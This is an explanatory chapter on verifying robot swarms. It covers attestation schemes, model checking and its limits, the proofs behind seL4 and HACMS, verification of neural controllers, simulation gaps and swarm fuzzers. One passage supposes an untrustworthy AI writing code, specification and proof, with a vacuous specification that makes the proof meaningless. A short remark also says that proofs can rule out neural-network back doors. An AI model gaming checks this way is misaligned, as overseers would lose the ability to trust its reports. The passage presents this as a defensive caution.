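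### Attestation of a whole swarm

Attesting 1,023 robots one at a time, at two seconds each, would take 34 minutes. In 2015, Asokan, Brasser and colleagues presented SEDA, the first attestation scheme designed for large groups of devices. The verifier contacts one device, which passes the request to its neighbours, and they pass it on until the devices form a tree. Each device checks the ones directly below it and adds up their results. The verifier receives the number of devices that replied and the number that passed.

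If each device passes the request to two others, 1,023 robots need ten levels, and they can all take their measurements at about the same time. If a measurement takes two seconds and each message between levels takes a twentieth of a second, the whole process would take about three seconds. Doubling the swarm adds one level, or a tenth of a second. In simulations of SEDA with up to a million devices, the time also grew with the number of levels. Its successor, SANA, published in 2016, attested a simulated network of a million devices in 2.5 seconds.

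SEDA assumes that attackers change only software. This is reasonable inside a factory but less so for drones that might land in enemy territory. Because devices check one another, an attacker who extracted the keys of one device could also falsify the results for those below it. SANA avoids this by letting the verifier check a combined signature, so it doesn't have to trust the devices that pass the results along.

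Even if all 1,023 robots passed attestation, that would show only that each one carries the approved image. They would all still pass if that image contained malicious code. Customers who installed SolarWinds' tampered update had exactly the software the company had signed, so attestation would have detected nothing wrong. Using one image for a whole swarm makes the swarm easy to attest, but also easy to compromise.

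The measurement also covers only what its designers include. If it leaves out the learned model or the mission file, someone can change either without affecting the result. If it includes the mission file, which is different for every flight, the operator would need a new approved fingerprint each time, and the computer that prepares the file would have to be trustworthy. An ordinary measurement would not reveal attacks that leave the stored program unchanged and misuse it while it runs, for example by sending a message that makes it execute its own instructions in the wrong order.

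Robots that are out of contact can't answer a challenge, so the verifier can't distinguish a compromised robot that stays silent from one that is behind a hill, has crashed or is being jammed. If the operator treats silence as failure, a jammer can make a whole healthy swarm look compromised, but if silence counts as a pass, a compromised robot can avoid detection by not responding.

One partial remedy is ERASMUS, a self-measurement scheme that Carpent, Tsudik and Rattanavipanon proposed in 2017. Each device measures itself on a schedule and stores the signed results until a verifier can collect them. For a drone that returns after an hour without contact, the record could show whether its software changed and then changed back during that time, provided the change lasted long enough for a measurement to catch it. The operator would learn of the change only after the flight, when the drone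 had already run the altered software.

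## What mathematical proof can establish

Even if attestation confirms that every robot runs the approved software, someone still has to show that this software makes the group behave as it should. Tests show this only for the runs performed, whereas a mathematical proof covers every case its assumptions allow, including cases nobody thought of. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell et al., 2019) argues that testing and simulation alone don't provide enough evidence to certify autonomous robots.

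### Model checking on a small swarm

Model checking automatically searches through all possible behaviours of a mathematical model of the system. In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues applied it to the alpha algorithm, in which robots turn back when they have too few neighbours.

A state is a complete description of the model at one moment. In the smallest version, the robots move on a 5 × 5 grid whose opposite edges join, so a robot that leaves at the top reappears at the bottom. Each robot has one of 25 positions, one of 4 directions and one of 2 modes (driving normally or trying to rejoin the swarm), which makes 200 combinations. Two robots have 200², or 40,000, combinations, and three have 8 million.

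A transition is a step from one state to the next, such as every robot moving one square. When a robot makes a random turn, several transitions lead out of the same state, and the model checker follows them all.

The property to check was that no robot loses contact for good. In the notation of temporal logic, each robot i must satisfy

G F connectedᵢ,

where G means "at every moment from now on", F means "at that moment or some later one", and connectedᵢ means that robot i has enough others in range, here at least one. A robot may therefore lose contact, but it must always regain it.

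If the property fails, the model checker produces a counterexample, a sequence of states that violates the property. With two robots moving simultaneously, the property held on every grid that Dixon and colleagues tried, and each check took less than a second. With three robots it failed. In one counterexample, robots 1 and 2 drive north, one behind the other, while robot 3 starts beside them and drives south. After one step robot 3 is out of range. It turns round and follows, but every robot covers one square per step, so it stays two squares behind. Five steps later, all three robots are back in the same squares with the same directions and modes, so the sequence must repeat for ever, which a test of a thousand steps could not have established.

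Dixon and colleagues reproduced the failure in a separate simulation and proved that failures of this kind on a small grid also occur on every larger grid. They traced the failure to the weakness that lets a swarm split when only one link holds it together.

The successful result for two robots depends on assuming that they move simultaneously. When they took turns to move, the property failed in every case, because a robot sometimes had to wait before it could react to losing contact. Dixon and colleagues argue that simultaneous movement is the better model, since the real robots check for neighbours several times per movement. That is reasonable for their robots, but anyone checking a swarm with slow or jammed radios would have to justify the assumption again.

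The property also becomes too weak as the swarm grows. Four robots could split into two pairs that drive apart for ever, and each robot would still have a neighbour. A model checker would correctly report that the property holds, even though the swarm has broken up.

### How the number of states grows

Clarke, Emerson and Sistla's *Automatic Verification Of Finite State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* gives a method for checking a model of a system against a specification, with a running time that grows in proportion to the size of the model and the length of the specification. But the model of a swarm can be too large to check. Twenty robots with 10 states each have 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer that examined a billion of them per second would need about 3,200 years.

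Model checkers can sometimes describe large sets of states with a single formula instead of listing each state. *Symbolic Model Checking: 10²⁰ States and Beyond*, a paper from the early 1990s by Burch, Clarke and colleagues, demonstrated this method. It works well when the states follow a regular pattern, but whether a new swarm's states will do so is hard to predict.

Another shortcut, called counter abstraction, records only how many robots are in each state. If 20 robots have 10 possible states each, every set of counts can be drawn as a row of 20 robots and 9 dividers, which separate the robots into one group per state. The dividers can occupy any 9 of the 29 places in the row, so there are C(29, 9), or 10,015,005, possible sets of counts. For N robots with s states each, the number is C(N + s − 1, s − 1).

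| Robots, with 10 states each | Tracking every robot | Counting robots per state |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 55 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 2,002 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 92,378 |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | About 10 million |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | About 4.3 trillion |

The counts don't record which robot is which, so they can't show whether robot 7 ever returns to base. They also don't record which robots are near each other, unless each robot's state includes its position. The alpha model has 200 states per robot, so 20 robots would still have about 10²⁸ possible counts. The shortcut therefore suits tasks in which the number of robots in each state matters more than where they are.

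Foraging is one such task. In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, Konur, Dixon and Fisher modelled swarms of 100 to 500 robots that search for food, grab it, carry it home, return without it or rest. They verified, for example, that the energy of a swarm starting with 2 million units never fell below 1.9 million during the modelled period, even as food became scarcer.

To achieve this, Konur and colleagues also replaced each robot's chances with averages, rounded to whole robots. In such a model, if 20 robots are searching and each has a 10 per cent chance of finding food, exactly two find it. In a real swarm, there would be a 12 per cent chance that none did. The proof covers every run of the model, but the model leaves out unlucky outcomes like this, which are often what a certifier most needs to know about. The model also ignores the time robots spend avoiding one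 another.

Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt, in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming*, kept chance in their model and so could handle far fewer robots. Their drones search for a person on the ground without knowing their own positions. Some hover as markers and hold a "virtual pheromone", a number that rises when other drones pass and otherwise fades. Drones in flight tend to move towards markers with higher numbers. With five drones, the chance of reaching the person within 30 minutes ranged from 98 per cent when the person was at one of the nearer positions to 4 per cent at one of the farthest.

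An exhaustive check was possible only for swarms of five, six and seven drones, on a computer with 196 gigabytes of memory. For larger swarms, up to 20, the researchers had to sample runs instead. Even the small models needed drastic simplifications:

- Time advances in steps of ten seconds, and one drone takes off at every step until none are left.
- Pheromone levels are whole numbers on a coarse scale.
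- Drones that return to base land and count as new arrivals at the launch site, instead of continuing their search at once.
- Drones never collide.

In the earlier simulations on which Gainer and colleagues based their model, 2.6 per cent of 7,500 drones collided over 500 trials. If each collision involved two drones, about one collision occurred every five trials. The model ignores collisions, which may be acceptable when estimating search times but makes it useless for checking the rule that drones stay two metres apart.

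### Swarms of any size

A proof for seven drones doesn't automatically apply to eight, and operators may not know in advance how many will fly. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) addressed this with a simplified model that represents swarms of every size at once.

One verification method tracks a single robot exactly and replaces the others with a list of the states that at least one of them occupies. When one of the others changes state, the list can't show whether it was the last robot in its old state, so the model includes both possibilities. The model therefore covers everything that a swarm of any size could do, and perhaps some things that no swarm could do. A property that holds in the model holds for every swarm, but a failure in the model might come from behaviour that no swarm could produce.

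Verification software can search for a cutoff, a number of robots such that a property proved for swarms up to that size also holds for every larger swarm. For the cutoffs that Kouvaros and Lomuscio use, a failure at the cutoff also means failure in every larger swarm. They tested the alpha algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid, with each robot needing two neighbours, and found a cutoff of three in about nine minutes. Checking three robots then took 15 seconds and showed that the property fails, so in their model it fails for every swarm of three or more robots. A direct check of five robots took 197 seconds, and one of seven ran out of time.

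Kouvaros and Lomuscio's later paper, *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, examines what proportion of faulty robots a swarm of any size can tolerate. The faults it considers are getting stuck in one direction, failing to detect neighbours and failing to change mode. The healthy robots always regained contact when one robot in four was faulty, but could lose it permanently when one in three was.

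The algorithm failed in the first study without any faults but succeeded in the second with a quarter of the robots broken. Both studies used the same grid, radio range and number of neighbours, but in the second the robots start out in contact and, between them, heading in all four directions. This seems to rule out the runs that caused the earlier failure. The fault-tolerance guarantee therefore applies only to swarms that start this way, and an operator would have to make sure that a real swarm did.

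Both results also cover any number of robots, but only on a grid of 25 squares. A thousand robots would average 40 per square, and because the grid's edges join up, a lost robot can hardly avoid meeting others. A proof for this grid gives little assurance about a swarm spread over open country.

### Where no general method can exist

Some systems have no cutoff. Suppose a robot needs another robot's help to fly each lap, and each robot can help only once. In a swarm of n robots, one robot can then fly at most n − 1 laps. The property "no robot flies 50 laps" holds for swarms of up to 50 robots and fails for 51. No number can be a cutoff for all properties of this kind, because a property with a higher lap count holds up to that swarm size but fails for a larger swarm. *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems*, an earlier paper by Kouvaros and Lomuscio,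 contains a proof along these lines.

A more general obstacle is that no algorithm can always determine whether a property holds for every size of a system, even if the system is finite at each size. *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* (Apt and Kozen, 1986) proved this. To see why, suppose a swarm of n robots runs a given program P for n steps and leaves its permitted area if P has finished by then. A model checker could check a swarm of any one size. But a method that always determined whether swarms of every size stay inside the area would also determine whether P ever finishes, which Turing proved impossible in general.

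Real swarms don't simulate arbitrary programs, but Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017) showed in *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* that this result applies even to very simple robots. Their robots move round a ring of numbered places. They have no memory of past moves and can't send messages, but each can see where the others are. The number of robots is fixed, and the ring can be any size.

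If the robots act asynchronously, each at its own pace, it is undecidable whether two of them can ever collide. The proof uses 42 robots whose spacing stores the numbers in a calculation. At the start, one robot looks around and chooses a move, but delays making it. The others carry out the calculation by changing their positions. If the calculation ends, a second robot moves, the first makes its delayed move, and the two collide. Predicting the collision would mean predicting whether an arbitrary calculation ends, which no algorithm can do in every case.

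Sangnier and colleagues also identified restrictions that make the collision question decidable:

- All the robots look and move at the same moment.
- Some of the robots may sit out a turn, but those that take part look and move together.
- The robots act at their own pace, but the algorithm never tells more than one of them to move in any given arrangement.

In the first two cases, no robot acts on an outdated view. The robots may start from any collision-free arrangement, so it is enough to check whether a single step can lead from such an arrangement to a collision. A program can write this check as a formula that adds and compares whole numbers, and pass it to an automatic solver. But whether the robots eventually reach a goal is undecidable, even when they all move together.

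A swarm whose messages arrive late resembles the asynchronous case. Designers can make such a swarm easier to verify by letting robots move only in a fixed order, though this slows the swarm somewhat. Limiting how robots communicate can also help, for example by having them pass permission to act round the group. *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, also by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, describes a procedure that always gives a correct answer for one restricted class of swarms. The paper applies it to the Beta algorithm, the version of the alpha algorithm in which robots share lists of neighbours.

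Without such restrictions, a tool must sometimes stop without an answer. Lomuscio and Pirovano's *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* presents a tool for swarms whose robots act partly at random. The tool outputs "true", "false" or "FAIL", where "FAIL" means that it reached no conclusion.

In one example, robots move along a track and try to stop between positions 19 and 21. Some have a sensor that can be wrong by up to two units in either direction. A robot with a sensor stops when its reading is 20 or more, and signals the robots without sensors to stop too. At position 18, a sensor robot has a 20 per cent chance of reading 20 and stopping everyone too early. Adding sensor robots makes this mistake more likely, because any one of them can trigger it. With seven sensor robots taking one reading each, the chance that at least one does so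 is 1 − 0.8⁷, or 79 per cent. For arbitrarily many robots, the tool's upper limit on the chance of a wrong stop was 100 per cent.

In another example, transmitters choose among four channels, which may be jammed. A message gets through 80 per cent of the time on a clear channel and 30 per cent on a jammed one. The tool calculated that, in the worst case, a group trying to deliver 14 messages in 45 rounds fails 51 per cent of the time. At a 30 per cent success rate, the group delivers 13.5 messages on average, just short of its target. The result holds for any number of jammers, but only because Lomuscio and Pirovano assumed that 30 per cent of messages get through on a jammed channel. A powerful jammer near the receiver might block them all.

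### Proving the two-metre rule

Some properties are easier to prove for any number of robots because they concern only two robots at a time. Suppose each drone flies at no more than 5 metres per second, reacts within a tenth of a second (including message delay) and can then brake at 5 metres per second squared. It covers at most 0.5 metres before it reacts and 5² / (2 × 5), or 2.5 metres, while braking. Two drones heading straight for each other therefore close the gap by at most 6 metres before they stop.

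If each position estimate may be wrong by up to half a metre, the estimated gap between two drones can exceed the true gap by up to 1 metre. Drones that brake to a halt as soon as their estimated gap falls to 9 metres, and then stay put, will therefore remain at least 9 − 1 − 6 = 2 metres apart. The argument doesn't depend on the number of drones, so it holds for three hundred as well as for two.

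Real flight software must handle continuous motion in three dimensions, which engineers analyse with specialised proof tools. Luckcuck and colleagues' survey includes one such proof for the control software of surgical robots. The simple argument above also shows how safety can conflict with usefulness. If every drone has a neighbour within 9 metres, the whole swarm obeys the rule by hovering in place until the batteries run out.

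### Proofs about the code itself

Everything so far concerns a model or an algorithm, and a programmer can make mistakes when turning a correct algorithm into code. Proofs can also cover the code itself. The best-known example is the seL4 kernel. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls which programs can use which memory and devices. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do only what a mathematical specification allows.

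The proof is written in a language that a proof checker can read, and the checker accepts it only if every step follows from earlier steps by a fixed set of logical rules. The proof is about 200,000 lines long and took about 11 person-years, plus roughly nine more for methods and tools that others could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel took only about two person-years.

The seL4 kernel can isolate the programs on a drone from one another. If the camera software contains an error or malicious code, seL4 can stop it from accessing the flight controller's memory, unless whoever configured the system granted that access. This limits the harm the camera software can do but doesn't make it correct.

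DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested the approach on aircraft in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which began in 2012. Kathleen Fisher, the computer scientist who started the programme, describes it with Launchbury and Richards in *The HACMS program* (2017). At first, a team of professional attackers could take control of an ordinary quadcopter. Engineers then rebuilt its software with verified components and with programming languages that rule out common errors. The attackers had six weeks and the full source code, but found no way to break in.

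The programme moved on to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. This time the attackers started with full control of the part of the mission computer that ran the camera, but they couldn't break out of it to reach the rest of the system. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes a flight in February 2017 in which rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick attacked the helicopter. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the aircraft's safe operation.

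These trials are good evidence that verified software can withstand skilled attackers on a real aircraft. But the engineers had not verified all the software on board, and the attackers' failure is a test result that covers only the attacks they had the time and ideas to try. Each aircraft also flew alone, and a kernel that isolates programs on one drone can't stop another drone from sending that drone false messages through a permitted channel.

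### How AI has changed the cost

Verifying seL4 took more than a year of an expert's work for every thousand lines of C. Few swarm makers could afford this, especially if they update their software every month, since each change can break parts of the proof.

By late 2026, AI systems can write long machine-checked proofs themselves. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes the proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. The company's models found the proof on 18 October and produced a version in Lean, a proof-checking language, a day later. Specialists used to need months or years to translate a major proof into such a language.

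Proofs about software usually take less ingenuity than this but contain many routine cases, which suits AI. The effort of writing a proof is therefore no longer the main obstacle to verifying small, well-specified components, and AI can also repair proofs after a software update. It is too early to assume the same for a whole swarm, because someone must first write an exact specification of the radio, the sensors and the air the drones fly through.

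A proof written by an untrustworthy AI can still be relied on if the checker is sound and the proof adds no assumptions of its own, because the checker rejects false steps whoever wrote them. But people still have to read the specification that was proved, at least as carefully as they once read code. Suppose an AI writes the code, the specification and the proof, and the specification is "whenever both drones have valid position data, they are at least two metres apart". If the code never marks any position data as valid, the specification is true however close the drones get, so proving it doesn't show that they stay apart.

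### Learned controllers

A learned controller has no readable instructions, but it is still a mathematical function, so researchers can prove things about its outputs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues did this in *Reluplex* (2017) for an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. This version consisted of 45 small neural networks with 300 neurons each. Each network took in a few numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scored five possible manoeuvres.

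A typical requirement was that the network advise a turn if another aircraft is close and approaching from a certain direction. The tool proved some requirements for every input in the stated range and found inputs that violated others. Some checks took more than a day. Katz and colleagues also showed that the verification problem is NP-complete, which means that the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

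Faster methods calculate upper and lower limits for each neuron in turn, but the limits can be too wide. Suppose two neurons always output the same value, between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one output from the other. The result is always 0, but a method that uses only each neuron's limits gives a range of −1 to 1. Over many layers, the limits can become so wide that the method cannot verify a safe network.

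Correct advice at each moment doesn't guarantee a safe flight either. To prove a flight safe, a tool has to combine the neural network with a model of the aircraft and calculate the reachable set, which is all the positions and speeds the aircraft could have within a given time. The slack in this calculation accumulates from one moment to the next. In a swarm, each drone's input also depends on its neighbours' outputs, so the calculation soon becomes very large.

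Cameras present a different difficulty, because nobody can write down exactly which images show a person. Tools can instead prove that small changes to a particular image, such as slightly brighter or darker pixels, won't change the network's answer. Such a proof doesn't cover other images, or a sticker that someone has chosen as a trigger.

A proof that a small neural-network controller with a few numerical inputs meets a requirement can protect against back doors. The proof covers every input in the range, so it would fail if a hidden trigger made the network violate the requirement. No comparable proof is available for the large networks that interpret camera images.

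### What every proof rests on

A proof applies to a real swarm only if its assumptions are true of that swarm. The argument for the two-metre rule fails if a gust pushes a drone forwards while it brakes, or if a motor stops. Someone has to support those assumptions with measurements, so even a perfect proof depends partly on tests.

Hardware can also behave differently from its description. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can change the data in the next row. A proof that a program can't write to another program's memory normally assumes that this never happens.

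Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for errors in three verified systems of computers that exchange messages, much as swarm robots do. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, they report 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or return wrong results. They found none in the parts the proofs covered. Most were in the unverified code that connected the verified parts to the network and the disk, and the rest were in the specifications and the verification tools. The result suggests that inspectors should concentrate on these three areas.

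Whether a proof excludes malicious code depends on how much of the software's behaviour the specification covers. The seL4 specification describes everything the kernel may do in response to each request. A hidden password would add a response that the specification doesn't allow, so the proof would fail. The proof covers all 2⁶⁴ values of a 64-digit binary number at once, so nobody would have to guess which value is the trigger. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this proof, because it concerns a single program that its developers wrote with verification in mind.

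The proof has to extend to the instructions that the processor runs. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013) compared seL4's compiled code with its C source and proved that they match. This check would expose a compiler that inserts a back door, as Thompson's did, but not a back door in the processor itself.

A proof of a single property excludes much less. If the two-metre rule is proved for the code on every drone, no malicious instruction in that code can make two drones collide while the proof's assumptions hold, but the code could still secretly transmit the swarm's position. Proofs about an algorithm, such as those for the alpha algorithm, exclude no malicious code, because whoever writes the program can add instructions that were not in the model.

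A proof also cannot show that the specification serves the wrong person. For example, a proof that an emergency shutdown like the one in Nemyx works for anyone who holds the key does not establish who holds it.

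## What simulation and automated search for failures can establish

Engineers can simulate a swarm even when it is too complicated to prove correct. They can repeat a mission thousands of times without damaging any robots, and have a program search for situations in which the swarm fails. Such searches have found serious faults in published swarm algorithms. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret.

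### From moving points to real flight software

In the simplest simulators, each robot is a point or a disc on a flat surface. At every time step, the program works out what each robot can sense, applies the local rule and moves the robot. The robots usually sense perfectly, turn instantly and receive every message.

Physics simulators such as Gazebo add weight, friction and sensor noise. In software-in-the-loop simulation, the drone's actual autopilot program flies a virtual drone. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) describes a simulator that supplies artificial sensor readings to the PX4 autopilot, whose commands move the virtual vehicle. With another autopilot, *ROSflight 2.0* (2025), the same software runs unchanged in the simulator and on the aircraft. Hardware-in-the-loop simulation runs the software on the drone's own computer. *Task Allocation of UAVs for Monitoring Missions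 via Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation* (2025) describes four such simulators, each with the same computer as the real drones.

| Level | What runs | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Moving points | The local rule alone | Motors, wind, sensor errors, radio delay |
| Physics simulator | The local rule on virtual robots with weight and friction | Faults in the flight software, most radio problems |
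| Software in the loop | The real flight software on an ordinary computer | The timing and faults of the onboard chips, most radio problems |
| Hardware in the loop | The real software on the real onboard computer | Real air and real sensors |

Simulating each drone in more detail takes more computing power, so testers often have to choose between realism and a large swarm. According to *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), the simulators ARGoS and Webots can handle many robots, whereas AirSim produces more realistic camera images but needs too much computing power for training large swarms.

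Running the real software doesn't help much if the virtual drone flies differently from the real one. *Crazyflow* (2026) presents a simulator whose model of the drone's motion comes from measurements of real flights. The simulator predicted a small quadcopter's path more accurately than a software-in-the-loop simulator running the latest firmware.

*Task-Driven Closed-Loop Design Optimization of Passively Morphing Quadrotors* (2026) shows how large simulation errors can be. In the study, a quadcopter flew through a narrow gap 50 times in simulation and 50 times in reality. The simulator underestimated the drone's typical maximum tilt by 42 per cent, mainly because the finished drone was 20 per cent heavier than the virtual one and its motors responded about 14 milliseconds late. Setting the simulator's weight, balance and motor response to the real drone's values reduced the error to 4 per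 cent. Simulators can therefore be accurate, but they need measurements from the real machine.

Radio is a bigger problem for swarms because each robot's next action depends on its neighbours' messages. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) points out that communication in simulation is nearly perfect. Real robots often slow to a safe stop when messages stop arriving, and simulators almost never include this behaviour. *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) describes outdoor experiments in which the drones' flight data arrived only once a second. A drone flying at 5 metres per second covers 5 metres between updates, so a simulator with instant messages could show a swarm obeying the two-metre rule when the real one would break it.

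There are separate simulators for drone radio networks, such as the one in *UavNetSim-v1* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2025). But combining simulators doesn't guarantee that the parts will work together on the aircraft. *aerial-autonomy-stack* (2026) argues that engineers underestimate how much information and performance a drone loses where its software and hardware components meet.

### One swarm checked at four levels

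In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared a formal model, two simulators and real robots on the same cloakroom task. Five robots, each 25 centimetres wide, wander at random through an arena 3.7 metres square, looking for three small platforms that hold people's belongings. A robot that finds a platform drives underneath, lifts it and carries it to a delivery area.

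The swarm had to meet three requirements:

- No robot enters a forbidden zone in front of the fire exit.
- No more than one robot at a time enters a buffer zone around it.
- Fewer than 10 per cent of the robots stand still for more than ten seconds outside the delivery area. One robot is already 20 per cent of a swarm of five, so in practice none may.

Abeywickrama and colleagues ran 200-second trials, with 1,000 in a simple simulator, 10 in Gazebo and 5 with real robots. The Gazebo trials used the same code as the real robots. For the formal model, they counted how many robots were searching, picking up, dropping off or avoiding something, and checked about 55 properties with a probabilistic model checker.

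All four levels showed robots entering the forbidden zone. This failure was easy to detect because the robots wandered at random and nothing in their design kept them away from the exit. The results for how long the robots stayed in the zone differed much more across the levels.

| Average time per 200-second trial | Gazebo | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the forbidden zone | 46 s | 73 s |
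| More than one robot in the buffer zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the buffer zone | 31 s | 80 s |

If the rule had allowed more than one robot in the buffer zone for up to 30 seconds per trial, the swarm would, on average, have passed in Gazebo and failed in reality. Part of the difference may be chance, because there were so few trials and the robots move at random. Abeywickrama and colleagues expect that more trials might narrow it, but say that running enough physical trials to find out would cost too much.

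The formal model is also weaker evidence than a separate check, because its numbers came from the simulators. A mistake in a simulator would carry over into the model, and the two would still agree. The model had a robot in the forbidden zone at 14 of 200 time steps with data from the simple simulator, and at 46 of 200 with data from Gazebo.

The model was more useful for finding problems in the design. It showed that robots in the simple simulation spent more time avoiding things than working, which could leave a swarm permanently busy without getting anything done. The verification engineers also noticed that the simulated robots had no separate step for dropping off a platform, and the designers added one.

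### Why counting lines of code is a poor guide

The cloakroom trials started from random positions. A fuzzer instead uses the result of each test to choose the next. For a swarm, it varies inputs such as where the robots start or how an obstacle moves.

A fuzzer needs a way to detect that a test has produced something new. For ordinary programs, it usually checks whether the test ran lines of code that no earlier test reached. This works fairly well, and *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites research that found a strong link between the amount of code run and the number of bugs found.

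Swarm software mostly repeats one short loop. A single run of the alpha algorithm executes practically every line if a robot loses its neighbours, turns back and avoids an obstacle. But the failure that the model checker found, in which one robot follows two others for ever without catching up, depends on where the three robots start. Once those lines have run, line coverage can't guide a fuzzer towards the starting positions that cause the failure.

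*SWARMFLAWFINDER* (Jung, Ahad and colleagues, 2022) reports that such counts barely change even between very different swarm tests. Comparing the drones' exact paths is too sensitive, because two runs of the same test can produce different paths.

### How SwarmFlawFinder searches

Jung and colleagues' tool, SwarmFlawFinder, measures how much each drone's behaviour depends on everything around it. In each test, an outside drone flies near the swarm and disturbs it without touching it. The search then goes through these steps:

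1. Run the mission and record each drone's position at every moment.
2. Work out where each drone would have gone if one object had been missing. Repeat this for every object, including the outside drone, the obstacles and the other members of the swarm.
3. For each drone, convert the differences into shares of the total.
4. Compare the pattern of shares over the whole mission with the patterns from earlier tests. If it is new, make a small change to the test and run it again. If it is familiar, make a large change.

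If removing object i changes a drone's position by Δᵢ, that object's share is

Δᵢ / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ),

where m is the number of objects. Jung and colleagues call this the degree of causal contribution. Suppose a drone would have been 3 metres away without its leader, 1 metre away without an obstacle and 1 metre away without the outside drone. The shares are 60, 20 and 20 per cent. If another test gives 10, 10 and 80 per cent, the drone is reacting mainly to the intruder, and the search has found a new kind of behaviour.

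The researchers ran one unchanged test 100 times and used the lowest similarity score among those runs as the threshold for counting two patterns as the same.

Jung and colleagues collected 46 swarm algorithms with source code to test, but 20 wouldn't run. Of the remaining 26, only four had drones that cooperated and allowed an outside drone to take part. All four come from open research projects, because commercial swarm software was not available. Each search for failures lasted 24 hours. A mission counted as a failure if a drone in the swarm hit an obstacle or another member, or if the mission took about twice as long as usual.

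| Algorithm | Task | Drones | Distinct flaws found | Found without guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Swarm | Fly in formation to a destination | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| SocraticSwarm | Search an area together | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Sciadro | Look for scattered targets | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Pietro's algorithm | Search and rescue | 15 | 8 | 4 |

SwarmFlawFinder produced 4,684 failed missions, which the researchers reduced to 42 previously unknown flaws with 15 underlying causes. The algorithms' developers confirmed all 42 flaws and 34 of the proposed fixes. A version of the tool that changed its tests without using the shares, shown in the last column of the table, found only 23 flaws.

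The number of failed missions can be a misleading measure of how many flaws a search has found. When Jung and colleagues limited the unguided version of SwarmFlawFinder to the area where the guided version had concentrated its tests, it produced slightly more failed missions for Adaptive Swarm than the guided version had. But it found only 16 distinct flaws, compared with 20 for the guided version, because it kept finding the same ones.

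Many of the flaws came from assumptions that hold on an ordinary flight:

- The leader in Adaptive Swarm had no code for avoiding its own followers, because the developers expected it always to fly ahead of them.
- The same algorithm judged progress by the average position of the swarm, so the leader could keep going while one drone was stuck behind a wall.
- SocraticSwarm could assign a task to a drone that had crashed, and then wait indefinitely for the result.
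- In Pietro's algorithm, a drone avoiding an obstacle didn't check whether its new route was clear.

An inspector might have noticed the missing code in the first example. The problem in the second is harder to spot because the instruction for averaging the positions works as written.

The repairs could also interfere with one another. In Adaptive Swarm, one fix made the leader wait for slower drones and another made all the drones avoid obstacles more strongly. Each fix worked on its own, but together they often left the swarm stuck. After Jung and colleagues adjusted two settings, another 24-hour search found no flaws.

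### Scoring how close a swarm is to failure

A search for failures can be more efficient if it measures how close each flight came to failing. *RSFuzz* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that does this for five requirements: distance from obstacles, speed, acceleration, spacing between drones and progress towards the goal.

RSFuzz calculates a margin for each of the five requirements. If drones must stay at least 2 metres from any obstacle, a drone 5 metres away has a margin of 3 metres. A negative margin means the drone has broken the rule. RSFuzz scales the five margins so that it can add them up, then averages the totals over the swarm to get a score. It then identifies the drone that probably has the most influence on the others, tries several positions for an outside drone near it, and keeps the position that gives the lowest score.

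Its developers compared it with SwarmFlawFinder, which they had to rewrite for Pietro's algorithm because the original code wasn't public. The table shows how many of the 2,000 missions failed, with the number of distinct flaws in brackets.

| Algorithm | SwarmFlawFinder | RSFuzz, one intruder | RSFuzz, several intruders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Swarm, 4 drones | 1,521 (20) | 1,803 (24) | 1,947 (25) |
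| Pietro's algorithm, 15 drones | 1,691 (5) | 1,961 (7) | 1,994 (9) |
| Howard's algorithm, 6 drones | 583 (2) | 1,047 (4) | 1,319 (7) |

RSFuzz found more flaws than SwarmFlawFinder in every algorithm, but it missed three that SwarmFlawFinder had found in Adaptive Swarm. All three made the swarm slow or stuck. The arena was full of obstacles, so RSFuzz's search concentrated on collisions, and the drones crashed before they could run out of time. A certifier would do better to use both tools than only the one that found more flaws.

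The version with several intruders assumes that an outside drone can appear instantly in a new place, so some of the failures it produces may be impossible in reality. But even without an intruder, between one and three in every 50 missions failed. The team also reproduced some of the Adaptive Swarm failures with small real drones.

The score also needs checking. Drones must stay neither too close to their neighbours nor too far away, which gives two margins, and the published formula uses the larger one. If the limits are 2 and 10 metres and two drones are 1 metre apart, the margins are −1 and 9, so the formula gives 9, which indicates safety even though the drones are too close. This may only be a misprint, since the smaller margin would give the correct result. But a mistake like this in the code would steer the search away from the failures it was supposed to find, and the final report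 would not show the error.

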